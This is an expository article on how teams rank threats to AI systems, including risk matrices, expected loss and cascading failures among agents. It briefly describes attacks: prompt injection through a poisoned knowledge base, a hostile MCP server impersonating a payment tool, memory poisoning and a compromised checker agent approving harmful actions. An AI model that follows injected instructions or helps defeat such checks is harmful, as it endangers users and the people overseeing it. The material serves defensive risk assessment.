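# Prioritising threats to AI systems when failures cascade or are correlated

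## How threats to AI systems are scored by likelihood and impact

Threat prioritisation means deciding which threats to a system to deal with first. Security teams usually rate each threat for how likely it is and how much harm it would do, multiply the two ratings, and rank the threats by the result. Teams that assess AI systems have adopted this method from ordinary software with little change. However, the method treats each threat separately, while in practice one failure can lead to another, and several systems can fail together because they share a component. Researchers have proposed several ways to adjust the scores for this.

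### Threats, exploits and AI agents

A *threat* is a way in which an attacker or a fault could harm a system. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threats, alongside hostile attacks. Recent work on AI still builds on this guide. An *exploit* is the use of a weakness to make a system do what its owner does not want. A power cut is a threat that involves no exploit.

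An *AI agent* is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, search or code. In conventional software the programmer decides in advance which functions call each other, but in an agent the model decides this while the system runs, as Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues explain in *MCP-in-SoS* (2026). A common coding flaw in one tool can therefore give an attacker a way into others.

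Agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, a weakness that older software mostly lacks, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* attributes this to conversation and instructions reaching the model as a single stream of input, whereas traditional software handles untrusted input only as data. An attacker can type the instruction into the chat window or plant it somewhere the system will look later. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that consults an outside knowledge base. Someone hides a sentence in the knowledge base, and the assistant then recommends a drug that the patient must not take.

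### Why teams multiply likelihood by impact

OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security, says a fixed system for rating risks will "save time and eliminate arguing about priorities". It also keeps a business from spending its effort on minor risks while more serious and less well understood ones wait. OWASP advises fixing the most severe risks first, even where lesser ones would be cheaper to fix. Some risks are not worth fixing. For example, a control that costs $100,000 and prevents $2,000 of fraud a year takes fifty years to pay for itself.

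The reason for multiplying likelihood by impact is clearest when impact is measured in money, as in that last calculation. *Expected loss* is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it causes. If a firm has a one-in-ten chance each year of an incident that costs $50,000, it would have about ten such incidents in a century and lose about $500,000, or an average of $5,000 a year (0.10 × $50,000). The firm can then compare a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, because both are expressed in dollars per year.

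NIST tells organisations to assess the likelihood of an event over a specific time frame, such as the next six months or the next year, by combining the chance that someone or something sets it off with the chance that it then causes harm. Impact is the magnitude of the harm.

Most teams have neither figure. They know roughly which attacks are easier and which outcomes are worse, and they record this on an *ordinal scale*, whose numbers give an order but not distances. A likelihood of 3 is higher than a likelihood of 1, but not necessarily three times as high. The team then looks up the two levels in a *risk matrix*, a table that gives a priority level for each combination of likelihood and impact.

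In OWASP's procedure, the assessor scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9, including the attackers' skill, their motive, and how easily they could discover the weakness. The average is the likelihood score. A score below 3 is low, 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The assessor scores impact the same way. In OWASP's worked example, the likelihood is 4.375, which is medium, and the technical impact is 7.25, which is high, so the matrix gives a high severity. But the business impact is only 2.25, which is low. OWASP advises assessors to prefer the business figure when they have good information about it, and using that figure lowers the severity of the same weakness by two levels, from high to low.

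The method probably caught on because it needs only two judgements per threat and no incident data, and because a manager who can't program can follow the result. OWASP itself used a version of it to rank its well-known list of web security risks. OWASP's *Top 10 2013 Note About Risk* (2013) explains that the 2013 edition combined prevalence, detectability and ease of exploit into a likelihood rating, then multiplied that by an average technical impact.

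The same spreadsheets often include scores from *CVSS*, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of a single software weakness from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database, or NVD, labels version 2 scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and from 7.0 upwards as high. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the system, advises against using the basic score alone to set priorities, because it measures severity and not risk. A grave flaw on a machine that no outsider can reach may be less urgent than a moderate flaw on a public website. Version 4.0 has further metrics for current threat activity and the user's own environment, but the calculation uses default values for any that a team leaves blank.

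### The method applied to AI-agent protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) applies the full method to four protocols, which are shared sets of rules that agents use to communicate with tools or with one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, connects agents to other agents, as do Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP).

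They listed twelve weaknesses, four each for the setup, operation and update stages of a protocol's life. They then rated the likelihood and impact of each weakness in each of four protocols, giving 48 pairs of ratings. Likelihood is high if, for instance, the design has no expiry date for access tokens (the digital passes that let one program act on another), or if an attacker can get in from outside through an open connection that nobody monitors. It is low if the design has strong authentication and continuous monitoring. Impact is high for large data leaks, unauthorised commands across several agents and system-wide outages, and low for a brief local fault that an administrator can undo at once.

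Low, medium and high become 1, 2 and 3, and the risk is R = L × I. Products of 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, 6 and 9 as high. The nine cells look like this:

| | Likelihood low (1) | Likelihood medium (2) | Likelihood high (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact high (3)** | 3: medium | 6: high | 9: high |
| **Impact medium (2)** | 2: low | 4: medium | 6: high |
| **Impact low (1)** | 1: low | 2: low | 3: medium |

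Anbiaee and colleagues' matrix is in effect OWASP's with fewer labels. They label the mildest cell "low" and the worst "high", where OWASP uses "note" and "critical".

In the operating stage, MCP and Agora had high overall risk, A2A had moderate risk, and ANP's results were mixed. The ratings for excessive privileges illustrate the reasoning. MCP access tokens rarely expire, and an attacker who steals one through a compromised component can issue commands as the legitimate agent. A2A tokens are also long-lived, but each covers a limited range of actions, so a stolen one does less damage. In the updating stage, all four protocols had risk between medium and high.

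Anbiaee and colleagues explain that they rated the protocols from specifications and documented design decisions, because the protocols were too new and too little used to have a record of incidents. A "high" likelihood therefore means that the design does not require an adequate defence, not that anyone has observed frequent attacks. The team multiplies likelihood by impact only to find the right cell of the matrix, and does not treat the product as a quantity in its own right. They present the formula as being in accordance with NIST, which slightly overstates NIST's position. NIST describes risk as typically a function of likelihood and harm, and adds in a footnote to its guide that its risk model specifies no algorithm for combining the values. Multiplication is customary in the field, but NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own rule.

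Anbiaee and colleagues also tested one of the twelve weaknesses in an experiment. MCP has no mandatory mechanism that ties a tool's name to the server providing it, so they set up two servers, one legitimate and one hostile, that both offered a payment tool under the same name. They ran 100 trials in each condition. When the agent's software took the first match on its list, it called the hostile server in all 100 trials if that server was listed first, and in none if the legitimate one was. When the two descriptions were identical and the software broke ties at random, it called the hostile server 52 times. The experiment shows that the weakness is real, but it measures only one of the two parts of likelihood that NIST distinguishes, the chance that the attack succeeds once a hostile server is in place. How often attackers get such a server onto somebody's list is still a matter of judgement.

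Other work from 2026 uses the same method. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the likelihood and impact of threats to a healthcare assistant from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, and a mix-up between two patients' records scores 3 × 3 = 9. Kumar and colleagues multiply likelihood by impact for 222 open-source MCP servers, using inputs from public catalogues of software weaknesses, and sort the servers into five risk bands.

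### An email assistant with three threats

The numerical example below uses a hypothetical company that gives its staff an email assistant. The assistant is an AI agent that reads incoming mail, searches the company's documents and sends messages. The figures are also hypothetical, but each threat has a counterpart in the studies above.

Threat A is prompt injection by email. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, perhaps by sending embarrassing replies to customers. The company estimates the annual probability of this at 0.30 and the direct loss at $20,000.

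In threat B, the assistant can open far more files than its work requires, and somebody uses that access to extract confidential ones. Considered by itself, this has a 0.02 chance of happening in a given year, but it would cost $1 million.

Threat C is runaway usage costs. The company pays its model provider by volume, so its bill jumps if the assistant gets stuck in a loop or receives far more work than planned. This has a 0.50 chance of happening each year and would cost $50,000.

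All three probabilities are *stand-alone likelihoods*: the company judged each threat as if no other threat had succeeded.

| Threat | Yearly stand-alone likelihood | Direct loss | Expected yearly loss | Levels (L × I) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prompt injection by email | 0.30 | $20,000 | $6,000 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| B: misuse of document access | 0.02 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 1 × 3 | 3 |
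| C: runaway usage costs | 0.50 | $50,000 | $25,000 | 3 × 2 | 6 |

The order by expected loss is C, B, A. The 1-to-3 scale gives the same order, with products of 6, 3 and 2, and under the bands from the protocol study C is a high risk, B a medium one and A a low one. The exact boundaries between the levels do not matter here, as long as the three likelihoods fall into different levels and the three losses do too. The product for C is twice the product for B, although its expected loss is only a quarter larger, but this does not change the ranking. With other numbers, the matrix can produce the wrong order.

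The example makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that each event happens at most once a year, so the company can use a single probability for each event instead of estimating, for example, how many times a year costs might run away. The second is that every fix costs the same and removes its threat entirely, so the company can compare fixes only by how much loss each would prevent. Real fixes rarely meet these conditions, and Microsoft advises teams to expect some remaining risk in any AI system and to concentrate on limiting the damage.

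The three expected losses add up to $51,000 a year. If the company can afford only one fix, the ranking favours a cap on usage, which would reduce the total to $26,000. Restricting document access would reduce it to $31,000 and stopping prompt injection to $45,000, so stopping prompt injection looks like the least valuable of the three. These calculations treat the threats as independent, even though the assistant that obeys a stranger's email can also open the confidential files.

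## When multiplying likelihood by impact gives the wrong order

Critics of likelihood-times-impact scores make two complaints, which are easy to confuse because the word "correlation" comes up in both. The first is that the rough levels in a risk matrix, such as low, medium and high, can put threats in the wrong order even when no threat affects any other. The second is that *dependence*, which means that the occurrence of one event changes the probability of another, can make a ranking wrong even if the company uses exact probabilities and dollar amounts instead of a matrix.

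### What is wrong with risk matrices

The best-known criticism of the matrix is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, fewer than 10%). Very different risks can land in the same cell, which Cox calls range compression. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings because they read the category labels differently. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) cites a study by Budescu and colleagues in which "very likely" covered probabilities from 0.43 to 0.99.

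A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) works through one of Cox's examples, which applies an American military safety standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the standard's highest frequency level. The first leak is rated a medium risk because an ounce is a negligible spill, and the second is rated high because ten pounds is a marginal or even critical one. But the first leak loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel as the second.

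The email assistant's scores can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the likelihood of threat B, the misuse of document access, were 0.04 instead of 0.02, and the company still put it in the lowest likelihood level. Its expected loss would be $40,000 a year, compared with $25,000 for runaway usage costs. But threat B would still score 3 and usage costs 6, so the matrix would still rank usage costs first.

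Eight to Late's 2009 blog post, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains why no choice of cells can stop a risk matrix from rating some smaller risks above larger ones. If probability and impact are both measured from 0 to 1, a probability of 0.2 with an impact of 0.8 gives a risk of 0.16, and so does 0.4 with 0.4. All the combinations that give 0.16 form a curve when plotted. The cells of a matrix have straight edges, so the curve cuts through them, and some points in a "medium" cell have a lower risk than some points in a "low" one.

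Cox then set three modest requirements to test what a matrix could still guarantee. Every threat in the top category should have a larger risk than every threat in the bottom one. A small rise in likelihood and impact should not move a threat straight from the bottom category to the top. Threats with equal risk should get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories. For a three-by-three matrix with evenly spaced levels, only one pattern of ratings meets all three requirements. It rates every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest impact as low, the cell with the highest likelihood and impact as high, and the remaining three as medium.

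The matrix that Anbiaee and colleagues used for AI-agent protocols differs from Cox's pattern in four of its nine cells. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since they never claim that their levels are evenly spaced. Cox's pattern also has a drawback, because it never rates a rare event above low, however large the loss. The email assistant's million-dollar threat B would get the same rating as threat A, the embarrassing replies, although B's expected loss is more than three times as large.

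Cox's harshest claim is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates his demonstration, which uses a two-by-two matrix that rates frequent and severe hazards as high, rare and mild ones as low, and all others as medium. Cox assumed that frequency and severity always add up to the same number.

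Suppose that number is 0.75 and 0.5 separates low from high on each scale. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 then has a frequency of 0.65 and counts as medium, though its risk is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.40 and counts as low, though its risk is higher, at 0.14. With these numbers, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so choosing between them at random would be more accurate than using the ratings.

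### A test on blood-transfusion data

This demonstration uses invented numbers, so Vatanpour and colleagues looked for real ones. They chose the risk of infection from blood transfusions because Canadian health authorities had published estimates of how common each infection was among blood donors between 1987 and 1996. They listed twelve hazards, from HIV to mild viruses that most people carry without noticing. For Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, they had to use the figure for the whole population instead. They judged severity themselves, using criteria from the UK's National Health Service, and made each step on the severity scale worth ten times the one below.

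Frequency and severity were negatively correlated in the data, which was the condition that worried Cox. Their rank correlation was −0.81, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the matrix still put the twelve hazards in a sensible order. For instance, Epstein-Barr virus was rated medium with a calculated risk of 90, while the largest risk in the low category was 3. Range compression did occur, as the low category contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread.

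Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after they added four hypothetical hazards. They generated these from a curve fitted to the twelve original hazards, in a range of frequencies where they had no observations. Two of the four, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium. TT virus, a common and mild infection, was still rated low despite its higher estimated risk of 10 on the fitted curve, or 3 on the original figures. The team concluded that Cox's concern was valid in theory but had limited practical scope in this case.

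This seems a fair reading, though twelve hazards make a small test.

None of the twelve risks reached the high or very high categories, probably because blood services had already dealt with the worst dangers, so the data could not show how the matrix performs on serious risks. The "true" risks also depend on the team's severity judgements. The study shows that a strong negative correlation does not by itself make a matrix useless, but not how often reversals occur in real lists.

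### The case for keeping the matrix

Practitioners defend the matrix mostly as an aid to conversation. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) argues that it gets workshop participants to discuss risks and sort them into broad groups, and that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. A risk in the top ten needs attention, and whether it is third or fourth hardly matters. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which risks to treat first and which to set aside for now.

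Cox anticipated the point about screening in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes. He grants that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and consequence rise together, but says they don't reliably identify the most serious problems when one rises as the other falls. He adds that this may be common, because many lists mix rare disasters with frequent nuisances. Lists of threats to AI systems often mix the two. So the defence of matrices works well for discussion but less well for screening, where their usefulness depends on what is on the list. Talbot himself says that a matrix should support decisions rather than determine them, and Vatanpour and colleagues agree. Krisper would replace the matrix with estimated ranges of probability and loss.

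### Correlation across a list and correlation between events

Cox's correlation describes whether threats with high likelihood scores tend to have low impact scores, not whether the threats happen together.

For the email assistant, the rarest threat also causes the largest loss, and the rank correlation between the three likelihoods and the three losses is −0.5. This figure does not depend on whether the threats occur together. It would be the same if the threats never affected one another, or if B occurred only in years when A did and A only in years when C did. Two threats with identical scores could likewise be independent or always coincide.

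If the company replaces its levels with good estimates of probabilities and dollar amounts, the reversals that Cox described disappear, though the effects of dependence remain. Cox's paper is good evidence against ranking by coarse levels, but the claim that cascades or shared causes spoil a ranking needs a separate argument.

### Why expected losses add up even when events are linked

A company that ignores correlation can still get its total expected loss right. Suppose a company runs two AI chatbots, and each has a 10% chance this year of a failure that costs $1 million. The table shows three ways the failures might be related.

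| Relation between the failures | Neither occurs | Exactly one occurs | Both occur | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | $200,000 |
| Always together | 90% | 0% | 10% | $200,000 |
| Never together | 80% | 20% | 0% | $200,000 |

If the failures are independent, the company has an 18% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $2 million, so its expected loss is $180,000 + $20,000 = $200,000. If the failures always coincide, it has a 10% chance of losing $2 million, which is also an expected loss of $200,000.

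This holds for any pair of threats. Write p₁ and p₂ for their probabilities, L₁ and L₂ for their losses, and q for the probability that both occur. The first threat then occurs alone with probability p₁ − q, and the second alone with probability p₂ − q. The expected total loss is

(p₁ − q)L₁ + (p₂ − q)L₂ + q(L₁ + L₂) = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂.

The q terms cancel because a stronger correlation makes double failures more common and single failures rarer, and the two effects balance exactly. So ignoring correlation is not an error in itself.

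The result applies to probabilities and money, not to levels in a risk matrix. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote states that risks in a matrix cannot be added up, meaning that no particular number of low risks equals a medium one.

### Five conditions under which dependence misleads

The calculation above relies on some assumptions. Each p must be the threat's full probability and each L its full loss, and two failures together must cost the sum of the two separate losses. The result also matters only to someone who cares about the average total, and who wants to know what the threats cost rather than what a fix would save. Dependence misleads a team only if at least one of these assumptions fails, which gives five conditions:

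1. The assessor judged likelihood as if no other threat had succeeded.
2. The assessor stopped counting impact at the first component to fail.
3. Two failures together cost more or less than the sum of their separate losses.
4. The owner would rather have many small losses than one huge loss with the same expected value.
5. The team uses the score to choose fixes, and a fix would save more or less than the threat's own expected loss.

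A threat's *overall likelihood* counts every way it can come about, including through other successful exploits, which its stand-alone likelihood leaves out. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write and release software. The company estimates a stand-alone likelihood of 1% a year that somebody will use the agent to release malicious code, at a cost of $2 million. There is also a 10% chance each year that an attacker takes over the agent through a poisoned software package, and half of all takeovers lead to a malicious release.

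The chance of a malicious release is 1% in the 90% of years without a takeover and 50% in the other 10%. The overall likelihood is therefore 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.059, almost six times the stand-alone figure, and the expected loss rises from $20,000 to $118,000. The email assistant's 2% likelihood for the misuse of document access likewise leaves out the cases in which a stranger directs the assistant to the files by email.

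NIST also uses the phrase "overall likelihood", but only for the chance that an attack both starts and does harm, as FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains. This definition covers the steps within one threat and doesn't require the assessor to look for routes through other threats.

An assessor can underestimate a threat's impact by leaving out the later failures it causes. Suppose one AI agent reads invoices and passes the amounts to a second agent, which pays them. If the first agent accepts a forged invoice, sorting it out costs $1,000 in staff time. One time in four, the second agent pays the invoice before anyone notices, and the company loses a further $80,000. The average loss is $1,000 + 0.25 × $80,000 = $21,000, but an assessor who looks only at the first agent will record $1,000.

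Two failures sometimes cost less if they happen together than if they happen separately. Suppose the two chatbots in the earlier example can each leak the same customer records. A second leak of the same data adds little, so assume the company loses $1 million whether one chatbot leaks or both do. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 19% and the expected loss is $190,000. If they always coincide, the chance is 10% and the expected loss is $100,000, so correlation makes the company better off. Correlation raises the expected loss when one system is the backup for another, because losing either is a nuisance but losing both stops the work.

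**The owner's preferences.** The expected loss is the same for a 10% chance of losing $2 million and a 20% chance of losing $1 million, but many owners would not consider them equally bad. An AI start-up with $1.5 million in the bank and two chatbots can survive a $1 million loss if one fails, but not a $2 million loss if both do. It therefore has good reason to care whether the chance of both failing is 10% or 1%. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that likelihood and outcome are never enough to describe a risk, because the decision-maker must also say how much they want to avoid each outcome.

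An owner need not dislike correlated losses. Wall recommends a model from behavioural economics in which each extra dollar lost hurts slightly less than the one before. With a parameter value from his own example, losing $2 million hurts only about 1.6 times as much as losing $1 million, so the owner would prefer the two failures to coincide. The model may describe how people feel about losses, but it is a poor guide for a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost the second million. Krisper suggests that organisations state in advance how large a loss they would tolerate at a 10%, 50% or 90% probability.

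**Choosing fixes.** A team that uses scores to decide what to fix can choose wrongly even if every score is perfect. If a takeover of the software-releasing agent described earlier costs $30,000 to clean up, apart from anything the attacker does next, its own expected loss at 10% a year is $3,000. But preventing takeovers also lowers the likelihood of a malicious release from 5.9% to 1%, which reduces expected loss by another $98,000. The *value of a fix* is the fall in total expected loss from removing one threat. Here it is $101,000, over thirty times the takeover's own expected loss.

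Correlation alone does not have this effect. If two chatbots fail together because they use the same faulty model, and neither failure causes the other, repairing one chatbot prevents exactly that chatbot's expected loss, while repairing the model prevents both losses. Talbot says that in risk management generally, a single measure usually reduces several risks, and that a team should therefore not choose measures by the rank of one risk.

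### Whether a careful assessor could avoid the problem

A defender of the usual method can reply that multiplication is not at fault. Likelihood means the probability that the event happens by any route, and impact means all the harm that follows, wherever it occurs. An assessor who applies these definitions fully has already counted every cascade and needs no separate factor for it.

Talbot tells assessors to consider downstream impacts as well as the obvious ones. In his example, a leaking pipe in an office kitchen causes a minor injury. The assessors first rate the risk as very low, but raise it to low when they learn from past incident reports that an internal committee would investigate the accident.

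The reply is correct about the definitions, and it explains why the first two conditions are errors in the inputs and not in the formula. It doesn't resolve the problems caused by joint losses or the owner's preferences, since neither is a property of a single threat. In practice, the instructions that assessors follow also often conflict with the reply.

FIRST tells users of CVSS to limit impact to a final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. In its guide's example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends a simple request. An attacker might well use the password to take control of the machine, but the assessor does not know whether the attacker can reach a login screen, so the assessor records only the loss of confidential information. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine, the assessor can assume the attacker will log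 in as administrator, and so counts the full loss of control.

This rule is sensible for a score that has to mean the same thing to every reader. But it leaves out further harm that is likely without being certain, and most cascades involve harm of that kind. Under the same rule, if a prompt injection makes an AI agent reveal an access token, the assessor would record the loss of the token but not what an attacker might do with it.

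CVSS partly accounts for the wider system. Version 4.0 has separate metrics for harm to other systems, so a flaw in a virtual machine that lets an attacker delete files on the host computer is scored as harming both. For a software library that many programs share, FIRST asks scorers to assume a reasonable worst case. The guide also shows how to score several weaknesses as a chain, but as optional guidance, not a formal metric.

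NIST likewise treats combining risks as a separate task. Its glossary defines *risk aggregation* as combining several risks into one to understand the overall risk better. An assessor who fills in a register one row at a time can follow the procedure correctly without ever doing this.

Recent guidance on AI acknowledges the problem but doesn't give assessors a rule for scoring it. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with five other agencies. According to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, the guidance lists structural risks alongside risks from privileges and design. A commentary on the guidance, *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, reports that it recommends isolating high-risk agents from one another and limiting the paths along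 which failures can cascade. These recommendations concern how to build a system, so a company could follow all of them and still not know what likelihood score to give a threat.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists modelling the interdependencies between risks as an unsolved problem. It attributes the problem to a lack of scientific or technical consensus rather than a failure to apply known methods. The paper mainly covers the harm that advanced AI could do to society, which is broader than threats to a company's own system, but both are hard to model because there are many possible paths and little historical data. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts several formats for a risk estimate, including a simple score such as "moderate" or a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high".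 An assessor can use either format whether or not they have accounted for the risk's links to other risks.

But if an assessor ignores the narrower instructions and includes everything, they count the same cascade in two places. The table shows the software agent's two threats under four ways of scoring.

| What the assessor counts | Takeover of the agent | Malicious release | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
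| Each threat on its own | $3,000 | $20,000 | $23,000 |
| Every route, in likelihood | $3,000 | $118,000 | $121,000 |
| All downstream harm, in impact | $103,000 | $18,000 | $121,000 |
| Both | $103,000 | $118,000 | $221,000 |

The true total is $121,000. In the second row, the assessor assigns the whole cascade to the malicious release. In the third, the assessor assigns it to the takeover and counts a malicious release separately only in years without a takeover (0.90 × 0.01 × $2 million = $18,000). Both methods give the correct total, but they rank the two threats in opposite orders. The last row counts the cascade twice, which overstates the total by $100,000.

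Double counting matters little if the company can afford only one fix. Preventing the malicious release would save $118,000 and preventing the takeover $101,000, so the scores in the last row are close to what each fix would save on its own. The scores are misleading when the company adds them up to set a budget or works down the list. Once it has made malicious releases impossible, preventing takeovers saves only $3,000, although its score is still $103,000.

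The careful assessor also needs to know that half of all takeovers lead to a malicious release. That figure describes the link between the two threats, so assessing each one separately won't reveal it. If the company then converts its results back into levels, the effort may be wasted, because likelihoods of 1% and 5.9% can both fall in the lowest level of a three-level scale.

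## How one exploit makes another more likely

To correct its scores for a cascade, the company with the email assistant needs to know how likely someone is to extract confidential files once a prompt injection has worked. This is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Statisticians write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. Threat B depends on threat A when P(B | A) is higher than P(B | not A). In the earlier software example, a malicious release depends on a takeover because its probability is 50% with a takeover and 1% without one.

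This inequality can hold without a cascade. Two chatbots that run on the same faulty model satisfy it, although neither causes the other to fail. In a cascade, the first failure contributes to the second, so preventing the first makes the second rarer. Incident records are often not enough to tell which case applies. If document theft is more common in years with a successful prompt injection, then prompt injections are also more common in years with document theft, so we can't tell from the counts which, if either, led to the other.

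The overall likelihood of B is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how often A happens:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

### Three ways one exploit can help another

An exploit can give an attacker access that another exploit needs. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a programming assistant that holds a powerful access token for a code-hosting site. The token leaks to a second agent, which is supposed to have fewer privileges. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request that makes it use the token to delete a private repository or make the repository public.

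Information can serve the same purpose as a token. After a year of attacking agents in tests, Microsoft (2026) updated its list of the ways they fail. One addition is the disclosure of an agent's internal details, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks a person for consent. These details let an attacker plan an exploit instead of guessing, whereas a leak of a simple chatbot's instructions mostly harms its owner's reputation.

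One exploit can also weaken the defence against another. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni et al., 2025) describes a pair of agents in which one checks the other's work. If an attacker compromises both, one agent produces a harmful action and the other approves it. Suppose the checker normally stops 95% of harmful actions. Once an attacker controls it, the chance that a harmful action gets through rises from 5% to 100%.

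In other cases, the output of one component becomes the input of the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for errors that one agent makes and another accepts as valid. These failures can happen without an attacker. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an agent that monitors a network mistakes harmless traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and start shutting down parts of the network, causing an outage.

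### The email assistant with the link included

In the email assistant example, one exploit provides access for another, because a stranger who can direct the assistant can reach files that only the assistant is allowed to open.

Suppose that if threat A (prompt injection) succeeds, threat B (misuse of document access) follows with probability 0.40. Otherwise B has its stand-alone likelihood of 0.02. With A at 0.30 a year, the overall likelihood of B is

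0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.12 + 0.014 = 0.134.

The expected loss from B rises from $20,000 to $134,000 a year, and about nine in ten cases of B now follow a prompt injection.

The table compares the expected losses with and without the link. The last column gives the value of each fix.

| Threat | Expected loss without the link | Expected loss with the link | Value of the fix with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
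| A: prompt injection by email | $6,000 | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| B: misuse of document access | $20,000 | $134,000 | $134,000 |
| C: runaway usage costs | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $51,000 | $165,000 | |

Removing A saves $6,000 directly and another $114,000 by returning B's likelihood to 0.02, for a total of $120,000. Removing B saves $134,000, and removing C saves $25,000. Fixing prompt injection has gone from the least valuable of the three fixes to the second most valuable, and the usage cap has fallen from first to last. The savings from removing A and B overlap, so the company can't add them together when choosing two fixes.

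The figure of 0.40 is hypothetical, but the company needs only a rough estimate of the link to rank the fixes. With these numbers, removing A saves $300,000 times P(B | A), which is more than the $25,000 saved by removing C whenever P(B | A) is above about 8%. Removing B always saves $14,000 more than removing A, because it also prevents the cases of B that occur in years without an injection.

It could also break the link between the two threats without removing either, for example by preventing the assistant from opening confidential files while it handles outside mail. If this returned P(B | A) to 0.02, it would save $114,000, almost as much as stopping prompt injection altogether.

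The example leaves out a possible link from prompt injection (A) to runaway costs (C). *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on one family of agents, describes hostile inputs that make an agent repeat actions or keep calling expensive tools. If the example included this link, stopping prompt injection would be worth even more.

### Why AI agents are prone to cascades

Conventional software can also suffer cascades, but several features of AI agents make them easier to start.

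AI agents often share credentials. OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for the risks of AI agents, describes attackers who take over one agent and use its shared passwords or delegated permissions to enter connected systems. The company may have approved those connections in advance, so the attacker's actions look like normal use.

Agents also store information and reuse it later. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini in which planted text distorted the system's answers weeks afterwards. Such a delay makes the link between two failures hard to notice, because an investigator who looks only at the day of the second will miss the first. This kind of cascade can happen within a single agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* traces how a fault can pass between an agent's planning, memory and actions.

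Agents that work together tend to accept each other's messages without checking them. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, this problem is worse when the messages are in ordinary language rather than a structured format, because an error can look valid in more ways. Agents also often lose track of the overall goal, so none of them notices when a result doesn't serve it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it.

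Finally, there may be no person between one step and the next to question something odd, as a clerk might by telephoning the supplier about a strange invoice. An automated workflow continues unless someone has built in a check. SC Media reports OWASP's concern that compromises can spread faster than people can reason about them.

A longer chain of agents does not always increase the danger, since each step is also a chance to stop the error. Sharma and colleagues point out that an agent that summarises a message may drop the malicious instruction by accident. But it may also reword the instruction in a way that a later filter fails to recognise. Assessors therefore need to measure whether a particular chain passes errors on.

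### OWASP's category of cascading failures

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists "Cascading Failures" (ASI08) as a separate category among its ten risks for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines a cascading failure as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and does more harm through their chained actions.

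The definition in OWASP's AIVSS is narrower because it requires a security compromise in one agent, which then affects other systems and extends the impact "beyond the point of compromise". Under this definition, the false alarm that shuts down a network would not count unless an attacker had planted it.

Adversa AI, a security vendor, quotes OWASP as writing that its ASI08 category concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". Snyk's training page *Cascading Failures* makes the same distinction. The initial fault may be a malicious prompt, a false statement by the model or a corrupted result from a tool.

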